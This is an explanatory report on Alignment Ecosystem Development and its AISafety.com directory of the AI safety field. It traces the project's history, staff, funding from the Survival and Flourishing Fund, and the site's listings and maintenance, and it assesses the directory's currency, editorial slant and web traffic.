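# Alignment Ecosystem Development and AISafety.com: who maintains the directory of the AI safety field

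## What the project is and how it developed, from its own announcements

Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) is a small, mostly volunteer project that builds and maintains websites for people who work on AI safety or want to start. Its founder uses the pseudonym plex. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, and AED's sites focus mainly on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. AED's best-known site is AISafety.com, a directory of organizations, courses, communities, funders, events and jobs, with an illustrated map of the field. Nearly everything in the directory links to other people's work.

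The directory's launch post, *AISafety.com*, said that newcomers already had courses, communities, training programs and funders available, but that people often reported trouble finding the right ones. *AISafety.com Fundraiser*, an undated appeal for donations by Alignment Ecosystem Development, repeats this and adds that people struggled to keep track of what they had found. Bryce Robertson, the site's project manager, later noted the related problem that lists of courses, funders or local groups are useful when written but then go out of date.

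The team based all of this on what it had heard, not on a survey or count, but other people's posts support it. The project announces its work on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on the EA Forum, its counterpart for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. LessWrong's topic page *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* collects posts on helping others enter or work in the field, as distinct from doing research. (The page's definition, last edited by plex in June 2022, includes connecting new people with key resources and maintaining the funding system.) Its posts from 2022 include a question from Gunnar Zarncke asking for all of the field's communication hubs, Vael Gates's list of resources to send to AI researchers, a cheat sheet of alignment organizations, and a list of resources for new researchers from a user named Akash. Several people were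 separately compiling much the same list, each in a forum post that would become outdated unless its author updated it.

### Two sets of web addresses, 2017 to 2023

AISafety.com predates AED's involvement. According to *About us*, a page from a preview version of the site, Søren Elverlin founded the group AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought the domain the next year. *Map of the AI Safety Community*, an early post that was cross-posted to AISafety.com, shows the field as a fantasy landscape drawn in a map-making program. The size of each city represents how much an organization contributed. The idea came from blogger Scott Alexander's similar map of the rationalist community.

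The address then went to a startup. Elverlin had left a software job to work on AI safety and formed a team with Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles. According to *Retrospective* (Elverlin, 2023), the company planned to use GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to automate office work for businesses and receive data for alignment research in return. In November 2021 Elverlin put the chance of success at 20%. The company found one client, which paid $1,300 a month for a preliminary project, but the client's own automation department started a competing version of the full project. Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing to build language models into Office. The research also failed. The team had hoped that GPT-3's mistakes revealed a general inability of language models to reason strategically, but experiments with GPT-4 suggested that GPT-3 had simply been a weak model. Elverlin closed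 the business in mid-April 2023. *Retrospective* ends by saying that the company was likely to make "a substantial pivot", but does not give the new direction.

plex had also started by buying domains. In an undated post, *Anti-squatted AI x-risk domains index*, plex described spending about $200 of personal money on some 25 addresses so that resellers could not take them first, and offered each one to anybody with a half-decent plan for it. Three of them, aisafety.world, aisafety.careers and aisafety.quest, later became the addresses of projects that AED built or supported.

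The first of AED's lists with a firm date is AI Safety Communities, a directory of online and local groups. Its announcement on LessWrong is dated October 28, 2022. By then AED already had a team, a Discord chat server, and a monthly call where people could pitch or join projects. plex and a co-author presented the directory as a "living document" that readers could correct and extend. At first, people who created an account still could not edit anything, and the team had to contact the software company. The approach later worked, and plex reported 49 online communities, a new section with 12 student groups, and a form for adding more. One reader of the announcement asked for a list of all such lists, which is close to what AISafety.com became.

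In a comment on *aisafety.community*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, an AED member explained that the site's moderators had initially kept the post off the front page because they expected living documents to fall out of date. The member wrote that AED considered fixing this problem a top priority. The moderators' concern was fair, and it applies to every list the project has published since. The only way to settle it is to check whether the lists are up to date.

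Over the following winter plex turned the collection of domains into a public database. In the announcement, *ea.domains*, plex reported spending about $2,100 on domains in total. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of that movement's main organizations, had added 215 that it was not using. plex also proposed building useful things first, without asking for money, and hoping that a funder would pay for them afterward. This partly explains why AED has so many small sites, several of which never got far.

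Another of those sites, AI Safety Training, is a timeline of courses, conferences and other events. JJ Hepburn of AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, announced it on January 21, 2023. AI Safety Support had compiled the database, and AED built the pages that display it.

The map came next. On April 6, 2023, Hamish Doodles (2023) announced it in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. It showed the field's organizations, blogs, podcasts, training programs and funders, with a short description and link for each. The entries came from a spreadsheet that readers could comment on. Doodles thanked plex for getting the project off the ground and Nonlinear, which supports AI safety projects, for paying for it through a bounty. In *ea.domains*, plex also says that Nonlinear funded the prize, and adds that plex wrote its terms and Doodles was to claim it. Neither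 source gives the amount. When a reader asked who would pay for the map's upkeep, Doodles knew of no plans. Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) later listed the map on a fundraising page as a project that it had incubated and was maintaining with an artist.

### One site from many lists, 2024 to 2026

That fundraising page also lists AISafety.com as a "close partner project" then being rebuilt into a central hub. The new site launched in May 2024. In the launch post, *AISafety.com*, the team described it as a "list-of-lists" and an entry point for newcomers, built on a small budget with volunteers' time and Elverlin's money. The team also asked readers for brutally honest estimates of how likely they were to use the site within a year.

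The credits in the same post show that little of the content was new. The map and the lists of communities, events and training programs, and volunteer projects came from AED. The list of funders was adapted from another list that AED maintained. The jobs came from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and the reading guide came from AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site. The launch added a common design and a single, memorable address.

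It also left some ambiguity about whose project this is. The launch credits name Elverlin as owner and funder and list plex among 18 volunteers. In a later forum comment, plex counted AISafety.com among the results of several years of self-funded work. *About us* lists Elverlin as project lead and plex as "Founder, advisor". These accounts can be reconciled, since Elverlin brought the domain and the money for the rebuild, while AED brought most of the lists and many of the people who maintained them. AED's general donation page now puts AISafety.com first among its current key projects and no longer calls it a partner.

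After the launch, the team looked for more entries for its existing lists and added new pages. Probably in the autumn of 2024, Robertson considered adding field-building ideas from old forum posts to the site's projects page, and asked the writers whether their suggestions still held. (Robertson described posts from September and December 2022 as two years old and nearly two years old.) The new pages included a list of advisors who offer calls to newcomers and a "Stay Informed" page of newsletters, books, podcasts and similar sources. The team announced the "Stay Informed" page in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* as something field-builders could send to people who asked for reading. Robertson also announced a fixed schedule for checking each list, and said maintenance had been largely ad hoc until then.

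On April 15, 2025, the second map replaced the first and moved to AISafety.com. Robertson (2025) wrote in *Map of AI Safety v2* that user feedback had shown that people relied on the 2023 version enough to justify a new one, and that its organization, usability and look could be improved. The communities page separately gained a smaller map of more than 100 in-person communities around the world.

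*AISafety.com Hackathon 2025* invited volunteers to a four-day hackathon at a house in Kent, England, in September 2025. The hackathon would have tracks for design, new resources, updating old ones, promotion and code. The announcement told applicants that the house had few rooms, that many cats lived there, and that everyone would help with the cooking.

A new homepage followed in November 2025. In *New homepage for AI safety resources*, the team wrote that the old design "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". User research had found that many regular visitors knew of only one or two of the site's ten resource pages, and often found the others useful when the team showed them. The hub had therefore partly reproduced the problem it was meant to solve. The redesign made the pages more prominent in the top navigation and was meant to steer each visitor to the relevant ones.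 The team was also considering a chatbot that would take account of a visitor's goals, skills and location. The announcement included no figure for how many people the team had interviewed, and it was published too early to report whether the redesign had worked.

The eleventh resource page, for people who want to start an AI safety organization, went up on April 19, 2026. It lists incubators, investors, articles, tools and fiscal sponsors, which are registered charities that receive and administer donations for projects with no charity status of their own. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, suggested the page because he kept sending the same links to would-be founders. The site itself had also begun with one person tired of repeating a list. Most of the earlier pages help people find a place in the existing field, but the team made this one because it thinks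 the field has too few organizations.

The team invited volunteers to another hackathon from September 17 to 20, 2026, at CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool also known as the EA Hotel. The invitation, *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026*, calls it a yearly event and offers free accommodation and meals. The team wanted developers and designers, as well as people with an audience and people who could promote the site page by page.

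### AED's other projects

AISafety.com has absorbed much of the work of Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), but AED had a wider range of projects in 2024, when it listed them for donors. The table follows that list.

| Project | Purpose | AED's part in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Existential Safety Map | Map of organizations and programs | Incubated and maintained it, with an artist |
| AI Safety Training | Courses, conferences and other events | Built the front end and maintained it |
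| AI Safety Communities | Directory of local and online groups | Built and maintained it |
| EA Domains | Reserved web addresses for future projects | Built and maintained it |
| alignment.dev | Hub that connects volunteers with projects | Ran it as its own website |
| Agent Foundations for Superintelligence-Robust Alignment | Online course | Produced it; launch under way |
| Flashcard deck | Helps people learn who does what in the field | Built and maintained it |
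| AI Safety Fundamentals Local Groups | Index of groups endorsed by a course provider | Took over its management from Julia Karbing |
| Grantmakers for AI Alignment | Network of people who direct grants | Counted it among its own projects |
| AI Safety Careers | Overview of organizations for new researchers | Built it; not launched |
| AISafety.com | Central hub | Close partner; rebuild under way |
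| AISafety.info | Interactive answers to common questions | Close partner; Robert Miles led it |
| AI Safety Events | Platform for finding events | Close partner; not launched |
| AI Safety Quest | Personal guidance and study groups | Incubated, advised and fiscally supported it |
| EA Gather Town | Virtual coworking space | Partner |

AI Safety Careers shows a limit of the build-first method. AED made the site at Kidd's request, but then nobody took on the content. On the funding platform Manifund, plex explained that the site mostly needed writing and editing, that volunteers had made some progress, and that a full-time contractor would finish it much faster. Volunteers can build a website in a weekend, but a careers guide needs someone to do sustained research on the organizations. AI Safety Events had not launched either, though the events page on AISafety.com now serves a similar purpose.

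Alignment Ecosystem Development's general donation page, which describes AISafety.com as a working hub, has a much shorter list of key projects: AISafety.com, AISafety.info, the agent foundations course and EA Domains. AI Safety Careers is no longer listed. The map, the communities directory and the training list are no longer separate items because all three are now on AISafety.com.

AED was already running the monthly call in October 2022. On March 24, 2026, the site's *Volunteer projects* page listed the call as "Paused", with Robertson as the contact.

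## Who maintains and pays for it, from staffing statements and grant records

AISafety.com has two paid staff, one full time and the other working about a quarter of full-time hours, and more than 30 volunteers do the rest of the work, according to *About us*. The page also puts the project's income at about $100,000 a year. The money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants, most of them funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The preview version of the page, from April 2026, still had Latin filler text in place of plex's biography, so the team may have changed other details before publishing it.

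The page lists four people. Søren Elverlin leads the project and works on the back end, the code and data behind the pages. Bryce Robertson is project manager, Melissa Samworth designs the site and builds the part that visitors see, and plex is founder and adviser. The page does not show which two receive the salaries. Robertson closed a video agency to work full time on AI safety, so he probably holds the full-time post. The volunteers usually join for a single development, design or user research task.

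Elverlin started looking into AI risk in 2014, after reading the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he runs a reading group that has met more than 300 times. Robertson and Samworth, who work on the site with him, both became interested in 2023. About a year before the launch, they were newcomers themselves, like the people the site is mainly meant for.

The credits from the launch in May 2024 show how the roles have changed since then.

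| Person | Role in May 2024 | Role in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Søren Elverlin | Project owner and funder | Project lead, back-end development |
| Bryce Robertson | Quality checks and resources | Project manager |
| Melissa Samworth | Design and front-end development | Product design and front-end development |
| nemo | Lead back-end developer | Not named |
| plex | Volunteer | Founder, adviser |
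| Other volunteers | 17, all named | More than 30, not named |

Robertson's job grew the most. Elverlin seems to have taken over the back end from nemo, and he no longer appears as the funder.

### How plex handed over the management

plex had decided to stop managing AED before the new site existed. In the autumn of 2023, Alignment Ecosystem Development asked for money on Manifund, a website where projects publish funding proposals, to replace "an entirely volunteer-driven structure led by one self-funded person" with three employees. plex had worked full time on such resources for three years without outside funding and now wanted to do research. Under the plan, plex would take none of the money but would help with the handover and remain available as an adviser.

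The three proposed employees had attended a hackathon that September to design and build a prototype of AISafety.com. Bart Jaworski had started a small web design company at 18 and closed it about a year and a half later because services such as Wix and Squarespace had saturated the market. He then went on to alignment research in Oxford. Rika Warton had volunteered for AED for about six months, working partly on the map. Siao Si Looi wrote and edited for AISafety.info and ran EA Gather Town, the virtual coworking space.

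All three appear in the launch credits eight months later, but as volunteers, and *About us* names none of them. Robertson, who was not in the proposal, now has the management job. plex did step back, but the people who took over were not the ones in the plan. The first risk listed in AED's proposal was that team members might find more valuable work elsewhere, in which case AED would look for replacements.

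plex did not leave the wider group of projects. On the website of Ashgro, the charity that handles AED's grants, Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* quotes plex as coordinator of AISafety.info. For AISafety.com, though, every source since the launch gives plex a supporting role, and none describes plex as running the site from day to day.

### Whose project AISafety.com is

AED's descriptions of the site are hard to reconcile. Its Manifund proposal listed AISafety.com among the partner projects that the new employees would support, next to AISafety.info and AI Safety Quest, even though the prototype of AISafety.com had brought those employees together. AED still called the site a partner project in 2024, but later collected donations for it under AED's name.

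The grant records are clearer for the period since 2025. SFF's list of grants for that year includes a general support grant to AED but none to AISafety.com. *About us* nevertheless describes SFF's money as the funding for "this project", meaning the website. So the site's salaries almost certainly come out of a grant to AED, and AISafety.com is now financially part of AED.

Elverlin, who brought the domain, is still the project lead, and the team calls the site "a community project, led by a few core members". It is unclear from the staffing statements who would decide if Elverlin and the rest of AED disagreed, or whether Elverlin still personally owns the domain. This makes no difference to most users, but it matters more to a donor who wants to support only the site, because a general grant to AED can also pay for its other projects.

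### The money before 2025

AED had received "zero funding" when it published the Manifund proposal, but two of the three candidates had support of their own. Looi held a paid fellowship at AISafety.info and had received free room and board at CEEALAR, the residence in Blackpool, from January to September 2023. Warton also had free room and board there for six months from September.

The full request was for $110,250:

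- $90,000 for three salaries of $30,000 each
- $5,000 for software and travel
- $10,000 as a buffer
- $5,250 for a fiscal sponsor, at 5% of the other costs

AED would also have accepted $36,750, enough for two full-time posts for six months. It expected to make progress on new projects with that amount while maintaining existing ones. With the full amount, it expected to bring many of them to a high standard and have time for more.

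One commenter, Kabir Kumar, asked how money would help AI Safety Careers, which as far as Kumar knew was not short of funding. plex suggested that AED could sponsor a writer at AISafety.info, because both sites would automatically use the text. The proposal was weak on this point because it covered so many sites that a donor could not easily tell what an extra $10,000 would buy.

The proposal probably did not raise enough to fund the three posts. In 2024 Alignment Ecosystem Development again asked for donations so that some volunteers could take on full-time roles, and said it had "primarily self-funded for most of our history". That appeal raised $13,965, less than half of one of the salaries in the earlier budget.

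Elverlin paid for the rebuilding of AISafety.com. When the site launched, the team turned down donations and asked readers for corrections, suggestions and volunteer time instead. Alignment Ecosystem Development later opened a donation page for the site, offering to spend the money on a designer, a content maker and developers' time. The page recorded a total of $0, with a next milestone of $100. The appeal on another donation page, *AISafety.com*, consists of one sentence about maintaining and improving the site, which appears three times. The team does not seem to have tried hard to raise money from the public, so the $0 total is weak evidence about whether people would pay for the site.

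### The 2025 grant and the fiscal sponsor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that Tallinn give AED $91,000. Under SFF's rules, this total includes the $10,000 "speculation grant" that SFF had already awarded AED before the main decisions.

SFF sets grant amounts through its S-Process. Twelve evaluators, known as Recommenders, each estimate how much good an additional dollar would do for each applicant at different levels of funding, then discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Tallinn specifies how much weight to give each Recommender, software calculates grant amounts from the combined estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the results. For AED, $86,000 came from the six Recommenders on the Main Track and $5,000 from the three on the Freedom Track. The Fairness Track contributed nothing.

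SFF designed the process to favor projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. The published table does not break the amounts down by Recommender. The award therefore shows that at least one Recommender thought AED worth funding at close to the cost of its present staff, but not that the panel as a whole did. The grant was a small part of a round that recommended $34.33 million in total.

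AED receives the money through Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. Ashgro is a public charity under US tax law, so it can accept grants from funders that give only to charities. It also handles accounting, expenses and personnel matters for the projects it sponsors. Ashgro typically charges between 5% and 10% of a project's revenue, depending on its size, number of employees and complexity. At those rates, AED would keep roughly $82,000 to $86,000 of the $91,000.

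That is somewhat below the $100,000 a year in *About us*. The team may have rounded up or had another grant. Either way, AED now employs fewer people at higher cost than it planned in 2023. For 1.25 full-time posts, $100,000 comes to $80,000 per post, but actual pay must be lower because the money also covers hosting and other costs. The 2023 budget set salaries at $30,000, which would have suited people who already had free housing but would have made it hard to keep a manager for several years.

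### Dependence on one funder

The team says SFF provides essentially all of the site's income. *About us* responds to possible concerns about motives by stating that the two paid members make decisions "based solely on what they believe will have the greatest impact", and that this has proven "totally aligned" with the funders' goals.

The first half of that is believable. Elverlin spent his own money on the site, plex worked for years without pay, and most of the team is still unpaid, which suggests they didn't choose the project for the income. The second half is less reassuring than the team seems to intend, because if the team and its funder have always agreed, nobody has seen what the team would do in a disagreement. This matters particularly for a directory, since the team decides which organizations to list and how to describe them. Tallinn's 2025 round funded many organizations in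 the same field, including $289,000 for MATS, whose Ryan Kidd suggested the site's page for founders. There is no sign that a shared funder has influenced any listing, and some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small. The team could still address the concern better by marking the listings that share its funder than by describing its motives.

Continuity is the more serious problem. If SFF declined to renew the grant, both salaries would be at risk. Volunteers built the site and could probably keep it online, but they tend to drop work like regularly checking hundreds of entries.

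In 2025, SFF began letting applicants take some or all of their funding as a promise to match outside donations, partly to make them less dependent on SFF. Applicants who agreed also got a boost in the evaluation. AI Safety Camp, a research training program that also uses Ashgro, took $110,000 of its $200,000 this way. AED's grant has no matching portion. AED raised $13,965 from one public appeal and nothing from another, so it had good reason to avoid money that depended on finding other donors, but the choice left it as reliant on SFF as before.

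The same funder also supports the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which works on the theory of alignment. The 2025 round recommended a total of $244,000 for two AFFINE projects, again through Ashgro. plex has described both AFFINE and AISafety.com as results of the same self-funded years. A change in Tallinn's priorities could therefore affect several of the projects around plex at once.

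A 2026 grant to AED remains unconfirmed. Applications for that year's round closed on April 22, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to announce its main recommendations in September. The team described SFF's support as "annual", which suggests that it was counting on a renewal.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the obvious alternative funders, no longer accepts applications, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. EA Funds ran the LTFF, which specialized in small grants that other funders found awkward to make. According to *Closing the LTFF*, about a quarter of its remaining money will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which takes applications at any time but concentrates on early-stage projects. AED's websites date back to 2022, so it may be too established for this fund.

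Most of the rest will go through Lightcone Commons, a new program in which several funders use the S-Process together. It plans to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and hold more rounds about every three months. Tallinn is one of the funders, so a grant from the program might not free AED entirely from its present backer. But the others include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and funders who want to support the same project divide the cost. Such a grant would be a more practical way for AED to gain a second source of income than another public appeal.

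## What the site lists and how it is kept current, from the site itself

AISafety.com shows the field on a single map and in separate lists for people who need something specific, such as a course or a funder. The map is an illustrated landscape with 16 areas, one for each category Robertson named when the second version launched. Below it, the same data appears as searchable cards, each with a name, a short description and at least one category. Discontinued projects go to a "graveyard" because the team thinks people should still be able to look them up.

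On March 25, 2026, the map had 312 listings, apparently not counting the graveyard. About 50 of them had more than one category, and the table counts these only under the first category on their card.

| Area of the map | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | MATS |
| Empirical research | 34 | METR |
| Funding | 33 | Coefficient Giving |
| Governance | 31 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
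| Research support | 25 | Ashgro |
| Conceptual research | 23 | Alignment Research Center |
| Blog | 20 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Strategy | 19 | Forethought |
| Advocacy | 16 | PauseAI |
| Resource | 15 | LessWrong |
| Career support | 12 | 80,000 Hours job board |
| Video | 12 | Robert Miles |
| Capabilities research | 9 | OpenAI |
| Newsletter | 9 | Import AI |
| Forecasting | 8 | Epoch AI |
| Podcast | 6 | Dwarkesh Podcast |

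Conceptual research (mostly theory) and empirical research (mostly experiments on AI models) together account for 57 listings. Almost twice as many, 110, offer training, funding, research support or career advice, which makes sense for a site that helps people into the field. The counts are a poor guide to where the field's effort goes, because OpenAI and a one-person blog each count as one listing.

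The 2023 map worked in much the same way for visitors, but the spreadsheet behind it was public. According to *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, readers could also send corrections through a form or on Discord. When the second map launched, the team was still only considering a link to the underlying data, which it keeps in Airtable, an online database service. The new map was better organized, but its contents were at first harder for outsiders to inspect or reuse.

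### The other resource pages

*Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) listed 11 resource pages in April 2026, including the map. The table covers the other ten. Its last column comes from the maintenance schedule the team announced in early 2025, before it added the media and founders pages. Most of the details come from preview versions of the site from around March 2026, so the public pages may have differed slightly.

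| Page | What it shows besides descriptions | Planned checks |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Subject area and creator | Every 3 months |
| Communities | Platform, activity level, main or partial focus on AI safety | Every 3 months |
| Events and training | Dates, entry bar, cost or stipend | New entries twice a week; changed dates every 2 weeks |
| Funders | Type, and whether they accept applications | Application status every 2 weeks; everything every 3 months |
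| Advisers | Status | Every 3 months |
| Media channels | Format | Not in the schedule |
| Volunteer projects | Contact and status | Every 3 months; with project owners every 6 months |
| Jobs | A filtered part of the 80,000 Hours job board | Automatic updates |
| Donation guide | Advice by amount and time available | Links every 3 months; full review every 6 months |
| Founders | Type of support | Not in the schedule |

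Accuracy matters most on *Funding*, the page that lists funders, because a wrong entry can make someone miss a chance to apply. On March 19, 2026, the page had 61 entries, of which 26 were accepting applications and 35 were closed. Two of the open entries had a closing date in May, and the other 24 took applications on a rolling basis.

The yes-or-no format can mislead, however. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) appeared as open on a rolling basis, which was true of its small speculation grants. The description added that the full S-Process runs once a year but did not give the 2026 deadline. Somebody who read only the status could have missed the main round. A forum user asked the team to add each funder's acceptance rate, because people with financial responsibilities want to know their chances before they change careers. The team recorded the idea but wondered whether low rates would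 put people off, and the March page had no acceptance rates.

The events page used to be "basically a collection of Airtable embeds", according to *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, the team's announcement of a redesign in the summer of 2026. The team split it into separate pages for events and training programs and added the entry bar and the cost or stipend. It also listed recurring programs, which should help people plan beyond the current round of applications. A weekly newsletter has sections for new events, new training programs, changed dates and open calls, according to *Weekly newsletter for AI safety events and training programs*.

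Despite its title, *In-person AI safety communities* also covers online groups. It grades groups from "very active" to "inactive", with no explanation of the boundaries between grades. The groups marked "inactive" include one connected to the team, an invitation-only Slack workspace for field-builders with plex as its contact.

*Self-study* has 24 courses and reading lists, 15 of them at least partly technical. They range from a 75-minute course by Google DeepMind to a 16-lecture series on language models. Some descriptions mention length or difficulty, but neither has its own field, so a beginner cannot sort by either. *Media channels* had 76 sources in March 2026, including 11 books. It shows only the format of each source.

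The *Volunteer projects* page had 38 entries in March 2026, of which 18 were active, 16 were looking for an owner and four were on pause. The projects looking for an owner included a travel fund for people in low- and middle-income countries and a public ranking of memes about existential risk. Most of the 16 listed one of two contacts, the Center for Existential Safety (seven) or Robertson (four).

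The *Donation guide* offers advice rather than a directory. It suggests that people with up to $1,000 to give and less than an hour to spend donate to a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where experienced grantmakers choose for them. They can also enter a donor lottery for a chance to direct a larger sum.

The founders page, *Founder Toolkit*, lists some of the same organizations as the funders page, *Funding*, but doesn't show whether they are accepting applications. Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures appeared on both pages, but only *Funding* showed that they were closed. The reading list in *Founder Toolkit* also favors starting new organizations. It includes several posts arguing that the field needs more organizations and one on how layers of middle management damage existing ones, but none arguing for joining or expanding an existing organization.

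### How a listing gets in

Anyone can propose an addition or correction through the "Suggest" buttons on the resource pages, the general feedback form or a comment on one of the team's forum posts. The team also finds many entries by reading the forums.

*Announcing Trajectory Labs*, by Gibney and Eberschlag, introduced a nonprofit office in Toronto where about 30 people could work on AI safety, with free membership and regular events. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded it. Robertson replied to the post that he had added the office to the map, and one of the founders thanked him. In March 2026 the map still listed it under research support, with a sentence describing it as a space for coworking and events. The listing omitted the funder and the free membership but included enough for a visitor to decide whether to click.

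The same thing happened with Aether, a small group that studies the safety of AI agents. After Aether posted *Aether July 2025 Update* (2025), Robertson added the group to the map and the communities page. In the update, Aether said it had about $200,000, enough to last until December 1, 2025. At the end of March 2026, the communities page still described Aether's Discord server as active. That may well have been right, but a check for broken links can't confirm it. Somebody has to look at the server or ask the group, and the schedule lists asking community organizers for updates only as a "maybe".

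Robertson's other replies show that he added a policy course, a bootcamp and a conference in Mexico City soon after they were announced. This requires no work from the organizers, but it favors groups that post on LessWrong or the EA Forum. Groups that announce themselves elsewhere, or in another language, depend more on someone filling in a form. The communities page covers Brazil, Vietnam, Japan and several other countries where much of the local discussion is probably not in English, so the team clearly has other ways of finding groups.

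The lists do not always agree. When a reader noticed that a funder was missing from the second map, Robertson found that it was already on the funders page and copied it over. One newsletter appears as *AI Safety Takes* on the map and as *Daniel Paleka's Newsletter* on the media page. These are small problems, but they suggest that at least some updates have to be made by hand in more than one place.

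### How current the listings are

The team was still making small updates to the map in March 2026. Between the versions of March 7 and March 25, it added the blog *Planned Obsolescence* and changed the listed names of two research groups.

An entry about European Union funding shows how the site adds and updates a listing. In 2025, Robertson saw a forum post offering AI safety organizations free help applying for EU money, and added the offer to the funders page. By March 2026, somebody had rewritten the entry in the past tense and marked it as closed. The page treats several other defunct programs the same way. For instance, it lists Lightspeed Grants as having given out $8 million in 2023 and been inactive since.

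The volunteer page is less current. On March 19, *Funding* described GiveWiki, a crowdsourced charity evaluator, as "no longer active". Five days later, *Volunteer projects* still listed it as active and looking for people to help it grow. AlignmentSearch is also listed as active, but its description is mostly about how it served as the basis for a later chatbot. AED's own entry, at the top of the page, still invited people to the paused monthly call, and there has been no sign since that the calls have resumed.

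The "last updated" date at the top of each page shows when somebody last changed the page, which doesn't necessarily mean that anybody checked every entry. Robertson moved the date there from a less visible place after a reader said that nobody would otherwise know the lists were current. But the volunteer page had both a new date and an old GiveWiki listing. Readers would learn more from dates on individual listings.

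Two other entries would help show whether the site keeps to its schedule. The March funders page listed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) as open. With a check every two weeks, that entry should have changed soon after the fund closed. A preview copy of the *Donation guide* gives June 12, 2025, as the date of its last update. If the public guide still had that date in 2026, the site had missed the guide's six-monthly review.

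### What the editors choose to include

None of the resource pages gives criteria for inclusion. The map covers "key" organizations, programs and projects without defining "key". The standard also seems to vary between pages. The team describes the funders page as comprehensive, whereas *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* introduced the media page as a list of top recommendations.

A preview of the home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, describes the lists as "focused on preventing human extinction from AI". This focus leaves out much of the work on present-day harms. The AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which study problems such as discrimination and corporate power, were missing from the map in March 2026. But the map included Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programs for altruists, and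 Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on all sorts of questions. Ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community seem to help an organization get in, even if AI is a minor part of its work.

The editors' views come through in the descriptions too. *Media channels* calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a "grounded, no-nonsense primer" on why superintelligence built with current techniques "will predictably lead to human extinction", which presents the book's disputed conclusion as fact. None of the 11 books on the page argues the opposite, and a newcomer could read them all without meeting a serious case that the risk is small.

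The map includes an area for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, although many people in the field think this work increases the danger. Its inclusion is not an endorsement. Six of the nine listings there, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also have the empirical research label because they do safety work as well. OpenAI's description says that roughly half of its safety researchers left during 2024, a detail the company probably would not have chosen to include. The area is also not a list of the leading developers. Meta, Microsoft and every large Chinese developer except DeepSeek were missing, while Gray Swan, which sells tools for assessing AI risks, was included.

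The cards do not list budgets, staff numbers or results, so a visitor cannot tell a large organization from a small one unless the description mentions its size. The cards do seem to be ranked, though. The funders appear in three alphabetical sequences, one after another, and so do the training programs. The simplest explanation is that somebody sorted them into three levels of prominence, but the map page does not explain the order.

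SFF, which pays for the site, is in the first group of funders. Its entry there calls it the second largest funder in AI safety, and the home page preview features it as "best for medium to large projects". SFF is large enough that any honest directory would list it, and the recommendation is reasonable, but neither the listing nor the recommendation mentions that SFF supports the site. The courses page handles a similar conflict better, because the entry for AED's own course names AED as its creator.

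## Who uses it and what difference it makes, from traffic estimates and users' reports

AISafety.com had about 38,800 visits in October 2025, according to Similarweb (2025), a company that estimates website traffic. The team has not put visitor numbers in its announcements, so there is no internal figure to check this estimate against. The table compares the site with some others in the field for the same month.

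| Site | Visits | Pages per visit | Average visit | Visits that ended after one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 1.8 million | 3.21 | 4 min 30 s | 43% |
| Alignment Forum | 279,500 | 1.87 | 1 min 48 s | 46% |
| BlueDot Impact | 161,300 | 3.62 | 2 min 17 s | 43% |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 70,000 | 2.33 | 41 s | 44% |
| AISafety.com | 38,800 | 1.95 | 1 min 34 s | 49% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 31,600 | 2.30 | 1 min 6 s | 45% |

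LessWrong had about 46 times as many visits as AISafety.com, but it is a forum where people return to read and argue about many subjects. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, is a fairer comparison because it also brings newcomers into the field. It had about four times as many visits as AISafety.com, whose traffic was closer to that of a single university research center.

Almost half of the visits to AISafety.com ended after one page. This is less of a concern for a directory than for a magazine, because a directory is meant to send people to other sites. Opening the funders page from a bookmark and clicking through to a fund that is accepting applications may count as a one-page visit.

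The next available figures, from Similarweb (2026), are for January 2026, two months after the homepage redesign, and do not include total visits. The average visit had lengthened to 1 minute 56 seconds, but the number of pages per visit had barely changed, at 2.01. If the redesign had led many visitors to more of the resource pages, that number should have risen noticeably. The comparison is weak, though, because better navigation can also lower the number by saving people from opening the wrong page first.

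Similarweb's estimates for a site this small also fluctuate. AISafety.com ranked about 850,000th globally in both months, but the January figures show a change of about 318,000 places, apparently from the month before. One month's visit total could therefore be far from the average.

### What a visit costs

If October 2025 was typical, the site gets about 466,000 visits a year. On a budget of about $100,000, that comes to about 21 cents per visit, or 42 cents for each visit that goes beyond the first page. Neither figure includes the volunteers' time.

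Neither figure is the cost of helping a person, because the same people visit repeatedly, volunteers check their own work, and some visitors find nothing they need. If one visit in 1,000 led somebody to a course, job or grant that they would otherwise have missed, the site would help about 466 people a year, at around $215 each. At one visit in 100,000, it would help about five people, at more than $21,000 each. Nobody has measured the real rate, and the traffic estimates are compatible with either.

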